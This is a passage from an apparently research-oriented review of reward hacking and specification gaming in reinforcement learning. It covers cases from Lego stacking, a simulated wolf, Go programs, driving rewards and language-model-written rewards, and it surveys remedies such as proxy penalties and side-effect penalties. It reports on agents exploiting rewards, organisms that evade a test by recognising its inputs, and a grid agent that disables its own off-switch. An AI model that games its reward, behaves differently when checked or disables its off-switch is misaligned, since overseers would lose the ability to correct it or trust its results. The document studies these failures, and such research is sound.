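In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another, but the arm flipped the brick over instead. Krakovna and colleagues use this case to illustrate how hard it is to specify a final outcome, describing a reward for the height of the brick's underside. Popov and colleagues attribute the error to an intermediate reward for grasping the brick. The reward calculation used the wrong reference point on the brick, so flipping it also earned the reward.

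The reward that eventually worked had these parts:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers approach the brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers are around the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaches the stacking position | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues ran into other failures while designing the reward. In one, the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In another, it held the brick but never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began.

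A simple calculation illustrates the second failure. Suppose that 100 steps remain, that holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, and that a stacking attempt takes ten steps without reward. Holding the brick throughout earns 25, a successful stack earns 90, and a failed one earns nothing. An attempt is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time, and an arm that succeeds once in twenty attempts averages 4.5. The best policy under this reward does stack the bricks, but an arm that is still learning earns more by holding the brick than by trying to stack it. A reward that rises as the held brick nears its place gives the arm credit for progress before it can stack reliably.

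A sparse reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise avoided these mistakes, but the arm never learned the task when every episode began with both bricks on the table. With an added reward for grasping, the arm made slow progress on grasping. A reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm learned to stack only with the full set of reward terms.

Popov and colleagues then went back to the sparse reward and changed where episodes began. They took starting positions from all along the successful runs of a controller that could already do the task, so some episodes began with the brick almost in place. With these starting positions, all the arms learned to stack from the sparse reward within a million steps of experience, which is less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. The sparse reward was not enough in a simpler version, which started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper.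 The method needs a trained controller or a human demonstrator, but it makes exploration easier without adding reward terms that the arm could exploit.

### Penalties that make giving up worthwhile

A simulated wolf became famous on the Chinese internet for running into a rock instead of hunting sheep. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, gives the rewards:

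- 10 for catching a sheep
- −1 for hitting a rock
- −0.1 for each second without a catch

After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. A wolf that hit a rock died and lost 1 point, while a wolf that chased sheep without catching any kept losing points as time passed.

Let p be the chance that a chase ends in a catch, and let D be the average number of seconds a chase lasts beyond the time needed to reach a rock. Ignoring discounting, and counting one sheep per chase, chasing is better when

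10p − 0.1D > −1, or p > (D − 10)/100.

| Extra seconds of chasing | Chance of a catch needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 0% |
| 30 | Above 20% |
| 60 | Above 50% |
| 110 | Not worth it even at 100% |

A wolf that catches a sheep one time in ten, after an average of 30 extra seconds, scores −2 on average, while a wolf that dies by hitting the rock scores −1. The reward therefore favors hitting the rock, even though the wolf that hunts catches more sheep.

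One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said the main problem was too little training, and with more iterations the wolves did learn to catch sheep. This fits the formula, since a skilled wolf has a high p and a low D. More training would not have fixed the boat, whose loop outscored even a completed race. A designer who didn't want to depend on longer training could set the penalty for hitting the rock above the largest possible time penalty, so that dying early would never score better than surviving.

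The wolf's penalty was the wrong size relative to the other reward terms, but a penalty can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies the highest-scoring candidates with random changes. Evolutionary search is not reinforcement learning, but its score, the *fitness function*, plays the same role as a reward. GenProg, an automatic program-repair system, limited processor time to prevent runaway computation. The search produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

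The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always presented the same inputs and organisms evolved to stop replicating when they encountered them.

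Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria fixed this by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. He kept the rule against faster replication throughout and changed how he detected violations.

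### Programs judged only on results

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. Lehman and colleagues report that opening with such a move won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

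In this case, the final result clearly rewarded a trick. Lehman and colleagues don't describe a fix, but limiting moves to a reasonable area or voiding crashed games would have blocked the trick while keeping the reward at the end of the game. They classify the case as the discovery of a software bug, not as a misspecified fitness function. A crash counted as a loss under the tournament rules, so the reward was wrong only if the aim was to play well.

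Their other examples include several in which the score was also a measurement of the finished product or the whole run:

| Goal | What the score measured | What the search produced | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk | Average ground speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Let the body settle before measuring |
| Creatures that jump | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Some tall towers that stood still | Measure the block that starts lowest |
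| Creatures that jump, second attempt | Greatest height of the block that starts lowest | Top-heavy poles that tipped over and swung their feet into the air | None described |
| A working sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Revise the score or forbid the behaviour |
| A program with the right output | Difference from a stored answer file | A program that deleted the file | Revise the score or forbid the behaviour |
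| Low-energy carbon structures | Energy according to a physics model | Every atom at the same point | Correct the model, which exposed another error |

The designers of the walking creatures and the program-repair system eventually got what they wanted by improving the measurement. But a new measurement can have its own loophole, as the second jumping score did, and the physicists working on carbon gave up after the second error.

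Giving a reward in pieces or as a total also seems to make little difference to whether such a loophole exists. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* describes a program that played Atari games and exploited a bug in Q*bert to get points. Its training method, evolution strategies, compares policies by their total score for a whole game, so the program had no separate feedback on each move. Reinforcement learning could use the boat's points as they came, but both programs learned to collect points in a way that nobody intended.

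### Go programs that give points away

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from a reward for winning or losing. The size of a win made no difference, and near the end of games AlphaGo sometimes played moves that were weaker than the best available. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, attribute this to the win-or-lose reward. They model the chance of winning as

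chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))),

where α is the player's expected lead in points, β measures how certain that lead is, and x is any bonus the player receives.

If the lead is 20 points, β is 0.5 and there is no bonus, the chance of winning is 99.995%. A careless move that loses five points lowers it to 99.945%, a difference that is hard for a program to detect. This reward is fine for someone who only wants wins, but it omits the margin, which matters to someone who wants to learn the best endgame moves from the program.

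Morandin and colleagues doubt that using the score itself as the reward would work, because a single point can change the winner, which makes training unstable. Such a reward would also favour reckless play. Suppose a program can choose between a certain win by one point and a gamble with a 60% chance of winning by 40 and a 40% chance of losing by 20. The gamble averages 16 points, so a program that maximised its expected score would take it.

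Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept the reward for winning in the program KataGo and added a smaller one for the score:

utility = (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin that KataGo's neural network predicts at the start of each search, and b is the width of the board. Wu set the weight c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens at large values, so the term mainly rewards modest improvements on the expected margin.

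On a full 19 × 19 board with c = 0.4, finishing five points below the predicted margin lowers the reward by about 0.066, as much as a drop of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of winning. This makes the careless move noticeably worse. The gamble is still unattractive, because if the predicted margin is one point, the certain win is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.29.

The added term also lets KataGo accept a slightly higher risk of losing in return for more points. Wu's stated purpose was to make the program more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. No comparison run removes only this term, so its effect on playing strength is unclear.

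Both parts of KataGo's reward depend on the finished game, so the added term measured more of what users wanted without rewarding the program any earlier. Morandin and colleagues changed the original reward even less. Their program, SAI, still trains on wins and losses, but the number of bonus points varies from game to game. When SAI is far ahead, its search can evaluate positions as if it had to give up some of its lead. If the player with the 20-point lead has to give up all 20 points, the careless move lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 8%. Morandin and colleagues found that SAI played fewer weak moves on a 9 × 9 board than Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor.

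KataGo also shows how to give a learner more detailed feedback without rewarding it for more things. During training, its network predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board, as well as who will win. If it misjudges one corner, the ownership error is in that corner, whereas the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Wu estimates that these extra predictions sped up learning by a factor of 1.65, which addresses the slow learning that Karpathy complained about. The ownership predictions add nothing to the reward, so the program can't increase its reward by exploiting them.

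### What a collection of failures can show

Krakovna's catalogue of such cases draws on several earlier lists and on submissions from researchers, and it held about 60 examples by 2020. The post that introduced it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to behaviours that are clearly hacks rather than merely suboptimal solutions, so AlphaGo's weak endgame moves would probably not qualify.

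The catalogue also includes failures that were not caused by badly written rewards. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI* quotes an entry about an agent that trained inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs. The fault was in the learned model, and the theorem about imperfect world models covers this kind of error.

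The boat shows that hacking doesn't require a sparse final reward, and the noughts-and-crosses program shows that a reward based only on the result can still be exploited. Cases in which someone repaired the reward are more informative, because they let us compare two versions of it on the same task. Ofria's organisms, for example, kept evading the rule until he changed how he measured replication.

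Collections cannot show how often each kind of reward fails, because nobody submits the training runs in which the reward worked. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna's list received new submissions after it attracted attention.

Runs in which the system learned nothing are also missing from the recorded cases, and sparse rewards produce many such runs. Popov and colleagues' arm never received the sparse reward when it started from the table, so it had no opportunity to exploit it. Suppose designers use dense rewards in 900 projects and sparse rewards in 100, and hacking occurs in 2% of the dense projects and 10% of the sparse ones. A complete catalogue would list 18 dense cases and 10 sparse ones, although hacking was five times as common with sparse rewards. With different invented numbers, the same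 catalogue could come from projects in which dense rewards were riskier.

The same case can also appear in several places. The AI Incident Database's *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games* records the CoastRunners boat as Incident 65, with OpenAI's post as its only report. The entry's automatic classification lists the timing as "post-deployment", although the boat was a training experiment. Even careful authors can classify the same case differently, as the two descriptions of the flipped brick show.

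Krakovna and colleagues add that nobody has an objective way to separate unwanted solutions from welcome surprises, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol. They also point out that a strong learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. A reward with no recorded failures may therefore be accurate, or may only have been used with weak algorithms. Estimating how often each kind of reward fails would require records of all the runs that used it, including those without failures, and a measure of how thoroughly each algorithm searched.

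## Studies of how designers choose rewards

Designers often have an accurate measure of success but train agents on a different reward. Several studies have examined this choice by surveying designers, watching them work, or recalculating their published rewards.

### Why designers leave the sparse reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) starts from the textbook advice that a reward should specify what an agent should achieve, not how. A reward that follows this advice is often sparse, and agents struggle to learn from it. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on such a reward, and most learned little. On a cabinet task, robots scored 0 with the sparse reward and 0.12 with a dense reward written by the benchmark's designers. On a task with a robot hand, they scored 0.05 with the sparse reward and 6.94 with the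 dense one.

Designers therefore write a denser substitute reward and adjust it by trial and error. They train an agent, look at what it does, change the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 had refined it this way. Seven had changed the reward after seeing an agent exploit a loophole, and 13 because the agent had stopped improving. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still describes trial and error as the approach most practitioners use.

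Trial and error probably catches the most obvious loopholes. But good behaviour after the last adjustment shows only that the reward works with the algorithm, settings and training length the designer used.

### The same reward under different algorithms

Booth and colleagues studied how designers choose rewards in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The true measure of performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

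A designer sets the reward per step for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The reward that matches the task is (0, 0, 1, 1). Booth and colleagues call it sparse, although it gives a reward of 1 on every step without hunger rather than a single final score.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 combinations of these reward values and ranked the combinations by how long the agents went without hunger. When they lowered only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the combinations again, the correlation between the two rankings was just 0.07, where 1 means identical. Changing only the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Part of this disagreement may come from rewards that never described the task properly, since the researchers had removed only the obviously wrong ones.

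A second experiment used 107 rewards written by human experts, all correct at least in easy layouts. The rankings of these rewards under different learning algorithms were again mostly unrelated. With the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), agents trained with the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while agents trained with A2C averaged 107 steps. For A2C and a third algorithm, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse one.

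A low score here can mean that the agent failed to learn, so these experiments don't measure reward hacking. They show that a designer who picks whichever reward trains best may be picking one that suits the algorithm.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to solve Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted a final combination.

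All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, yet 29 of the 30 participants shaped theirs. The designers of the ten agents with the best cumulative performance each received a $10 bonus. This gave participants some reason to shape their rewards, because measuring cumulative performance favours fast learning.

Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were close together, but only 14 still did when they were far apart. The other 16, or 53%, failed to encode the task. The researchers computed the best policy for each reward directly instead of relying on a training run, so these failures come from the rewards themselves.

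One participant submitted (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which pays 0.5 for every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is thirsty on about one step in eleven, so it earns roughly 0.45 per step without ever eating. A rough calculation compares this with walking to the food, eating until thirsty and walking back:

| Distance from water to food | Reward per step for going back and forth | Reward per step for staying at the water |
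|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 9 steps | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Booth and colleagues found that the reward works in the easy layout and fails in the hard one. Under the sparse reward, an agent that stays at the water earns nothing at either distance. Potential-based shaping would also have avoided the problem, by adding a reward when the agent quenches its thirst and subtracting it when thirst returns.

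The participants' comments suggest how such mistakes happen. About 83% chose rewards by judging how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. "Not thirsty" is better than "thirsty", so a positive reward seemed right, but an agent can collect that reward on every step.

Many participants also overfitted. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The criterion is lenient, since a reward counted as clearly better if it gave about four more steps without hunger per episode under any one algorithm. When the researchers averaged over all three algorithms, the share was 11 of 24 (46%).

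### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published rewards have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details, and developed eight checks for faults in a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

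| Check | What it looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no assurance that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the 8 examined closely discussed such an assurance |
| Preference order | A worse trip with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores above parking at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
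| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but earns or costs nothing | No count |
| Redundant attribute | One outcome counted twice | No count |
| Trial and error | A reward tuned until the agent does well | All 8 papers whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or task | 9 of 10 papers |

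Knox and colleagues tested whether rewards rank outcomes as people would, by comparing a car that drives well and then crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. People would presumably prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that could be tested gave the crash a higher return. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, for example, adds 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes gets a return of 501 and the parked car gets 0.

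All seven of these rewards included shaping, and the two that ranked the trips correctly did not. Nine rewards are too few to support a firm conclusion, and one of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash harms nobody. Still, the pattern occurs because a car rewarded for every metre or every second at speed keeps that reward after it crashes.

The two unshaped rewards then failed the check on risk. One, for crossing a busy junction, gives −0.01 at each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that the time limit is 20 seconds:

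parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

successful crossing: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

If p is the chance of crossing safely, driving and parking have equal returns when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835.

Driving therefore scores higher than parking unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this rate is equivalent to one crash every 0.11 km.

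The strictest of the nine rewards required only about 1 km of driving per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash 2,000 times less often. The collision penalty in the junction reward would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000 to require a crash rate as low as those teenagers'.

With a penalty that large, a car that cannot yet drive would learn to stay parked, much as the wolf learned to hit the rock. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

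### Scoring a reward by its rankings

Comparing preferences can also help designers before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of trips matches a person's. In its example, the reward is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, while most people would rank it below. The other five of the six comparisons among these four options agree, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the trips have the same starting conditions.

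Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards, with and without the score. Looking at the rewards alone, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. With the score, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% when they also had a chart of the rankings. However, the "expert" ranking behind the score came from the true task measure, and a real expert might not rank as consistently.

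### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and their first attempts contain some of the same errors. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to add shaping to grid-world puzzles with sparse rewards. The table shows the share of episodes in which the trained agents succeeded, averaged over ten runs.

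| Puzzle | Sparse reward only | Model's first attempt | Model's revised reward | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped on the two puzzles that agents rarely solved with the sparse reward. They hurt performance on the other two, where agents already made some progress, and the human-written shaping also hurt performance in FourRooms.

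In one DoorKey run, the model's reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding", and it is the same mistake as rewarding a Hungry Thirsty agent for every step without thirst. Other reward functions failed because the model made errors about the environment's code, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared once the prompt described the code fully.

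Before the model revised a reward, a program ran a short training trial and sent the model the results with a warning about the likely fault. Much of the improvement seems to come from giving the model a list of common mistakes. On KeyCorridor, the success rate was 11.5% when the model revised from the results alone and 70.7% when it also had the list. When Wang and colleagues gave models the same list and a full description of the code before the first attempt, revising the rewards produced no statistically reliable gain for any of three models, including the much larger Claude Opus 5.

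The warning for reward hacking went off when an agent earned a lot of shaped reward but seldom succeeded. In a test with only three runs, success on KeyCorridor was 71% with the warning and 100% without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the warning gave false alarms, since an agent that has learned only the early stages of a task can show the same pattern.

Chang and colleagues automate trial and error on a larger scale. In each round, their system has a language model write 16 rewards, trains an agent on each, and keeps those whose agents do best on a separate task measure. The resulting rewards beat the human-written ones on all six tasks in one robot benchmark, raising the score on the cabinet task from 0.12 to 1. This selection removes rewards that agents exploit while doing poorly on the task measure, but it can't detect a fault in the measure itself. Booth and colleagues' results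 suggest that the winning rewards may suit the algorithm used to select them.

### What follows for the final-score explanation

Designers introduced many of the errors in these studies when they moved away from a sparse measure of the task. In Hungry Thirsty, the sparse reward was correct, and more than half the experts replaced it with one that could be wrong. In the driving papers, the rewards that favoured a crash were those with added terms for progress, speed or style. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding only the result encourages hacking and that rewards along the way prevent it.

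The evidence better fits a weaker version of the explanation, that sparse rewards can lead to hacking indirectly. They are hard to learn from, which pushes designers towards dense rewards that agents can exploit. But difficulty of learning can't be the only reason designers add shaping, because the Hungry Thirsty participants added it when they didn't need it.

The evidence is also one-sided, because Booth and colleagues defined the task by its sparse measure and so could not have found a fault in that measure. The junction reward shows that an unshaped reward can be badly wrong when its designers misjudge how much an outcome matters. The samples are small, and Hungry Thirsty is one simple game in which designers control only four numbers. The driving papers date from 2017 to 2020, and their designers may have cared more about getting a car to move in a simulator than about acceptable crash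 rates on real roads.

Both groups of researchers recommend writing two rewards, a task reward that defines the task and a shaped reward that helps the agent learn. Designers can then change the shaped reward as often as they like and still judge every agent by the task reward. If they had only the shaped reward, an agent that stayed at the water would look like a success.

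## Experiments with hand-written rewards

Some experimenters write down the true reward, train an agent only on a deliberately flawed proxy, and track both rewards during training. This lets them watch hacking develop and vary one condition at a time.

### Nine flawed proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested hand-written rewards in four simulated settings. In the first, a learned policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, the policy tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The third is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. In the fourth, the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

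The nine proxies contain three kinds of error. Some measure the right things but weight them wrongly. Others use the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. One has the wrong scope because it measures too small an area. For example, a city that monitored speed only on its highways could push congestion onto local streets without lowering its score.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Error | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
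|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Charges too little for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed for commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Charges too little for harm to health | Weights | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
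| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk for cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. It fell in one of the four cases where the proxy reward used the wrong weights, and in three of the four where it used the wrong concepts. They chose the proxies themselves, so these counts don't estimate how often real rewards fail.

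Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, the proxy with the wrong weights did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the outbreak task, more testing gave the policy better information, but the true reward fell slightly.

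### The car that stops on the ramp

In one of the traffic cases, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic a little, while larger networks kept their car stopped on the ramp.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 3 km to go. If the ramp car merges, every car drives at 25 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second.

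| The ramp car | Average speed | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 25 m/s | 120 s |
| Waits, and takes half an hour in all | 28.6 m/s | 181 s |

Blocking the ramp saves each highway car 20 seconds, or 400 seconds in total. The average trip therefore gets longer once the stranded car's trip takes more than 520 seconds, and it can keep growing without limit. Average speed is still higher with the ramp blocked as long as fewer than four cars are stuck.

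The change from merging to stopping was abrupt, as changes were in four of the five harmful cases. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions* and warn that they are hard to predict from trends in smaller networks. In the outbreak simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it was politically damaging, which the proxy did not measure.

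A flawed proxy can also work well. The Riverraid proxy with the shooting penalty rewarded the plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

Checking whether proxy and true reward were positively correlated would not have exposed most of the harmful proxies. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it clearly positive in most cases, even for policies that were hacking. It was negative only when the proxy used average speed at the merge.

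### Staying close to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a *reference policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This excludes rewards unrelated to the goal. Hacking means earning less true reward than the reference policy, so a merely mediocre result doesn't count.

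Average speed counts as a proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. But drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic provides no evidence about how good the proxy is when a car does.

The remedy that follows is to train on the proxy and penalise the policy for going where the reference policy rarely goes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

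Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how differently the new and reference policies distribute their visits across state-action pairs. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's for each pair, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

Suppose r = 0.8. If a policy raises the proxy by 0.8 with χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. If it raises the proxy by 1.5 with χ² = 9, the bound is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8 = −0.375, so the true reward may fall. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that enters situations the reference policy never visits.

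It is more common to penalise differences in action probabilities at each step, as language-model developers do with their KL penalty. Small differences can accumulate. If slightly smaller insulin doses let a patient's blood glucose rise by an extra 1 mg/dL at each five-minute step, no single dose looks unusual, but after twelve hours glucose is 144 mg/dL higher. Laidlaw and colleagues found such a case in the diabetes simulator, where the policy's doses stayed close to the reference policy's while the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost every penalty of this kind fails to guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

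The choice of χ² over KL divergence matters most when the new policy is far from the reference policy. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends 10%, χ² is 0.82 and KL is 0.14. If the new policy spends 50% of its time there, χ² is 24.3 and KL is 1.6.

Nobody can calculate visit frequencies directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimated the penalty from its output. They tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' settings and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Traffic and diabetes rewards are in thousands, and higher is better.

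| Training | Traffic | COVID-19 | Diabetes | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training produced a policy much worse than the reference policy. Either penalty prevented most of that damage, but penalising visits also allowed real improvement. In the diabetes task, it achieved about 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, while the penalty on actions achieved none. In the outbreak task, it achieved only about 11%. A good response to an epidemic may differ greatly from the reference policy, in which case any penalty for departing from that policy would also discourage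 the good response.

These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers identified by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a designer couldn't do this in practice. The theorem recommends a strength, but that strength depends on r, which is also unknown. Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that the second network received too few updates to estimate the penalty accurately, so policies still went to places that the reference policy never visited. More updates reduced this problem.

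Liu and colleagues instead train against the least favourable reward that still has an assumed correlation r with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' and remained competitive on the true reward. They chose r by comparing worst-case returns, which doesn't require the true reward, and settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for diabetes. But they acknowledge that when the real correlation is unknown, it is hard to say which worst case matters.

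### Charging for side effects

Staying close to a reference policy only helps if a tolerable one exists. Another approach penalises *side effects*, which are changes to the world that the task doesn't require. A designer can reward a factory robot for assembling widgets, but can't list everything it might break.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called *attainable utility preservation*, which doesn't require such a list. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. The agent learns how much of each it could still collect, and it pays for actions that change those amounts:

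R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the severity of the penalty.

Suppose an agent that does nothing could still collect 10 on one auxiliary reward and 20 on another. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, lowers what the agent can collect on the first from 10 to 4. The penalty is this drop of 6 divided by the total of 30, or 0.2, times λ. Pushing the crate somewhere it can be moved back from lowers the first only to 9.9, so the penalty is about 0.003 times λ. The penalty is designed on the assumption that irreversible damage makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designer failed to write down.

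Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small grids. An ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent with the penalty avoided all three, and it also passed two tests of whether the penalty itself creates bad incentives. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough in the crate grid. The agent with the penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model passed four of the five tests but disabled the off-switch, because it compared the effects of its actions only one step ahead.

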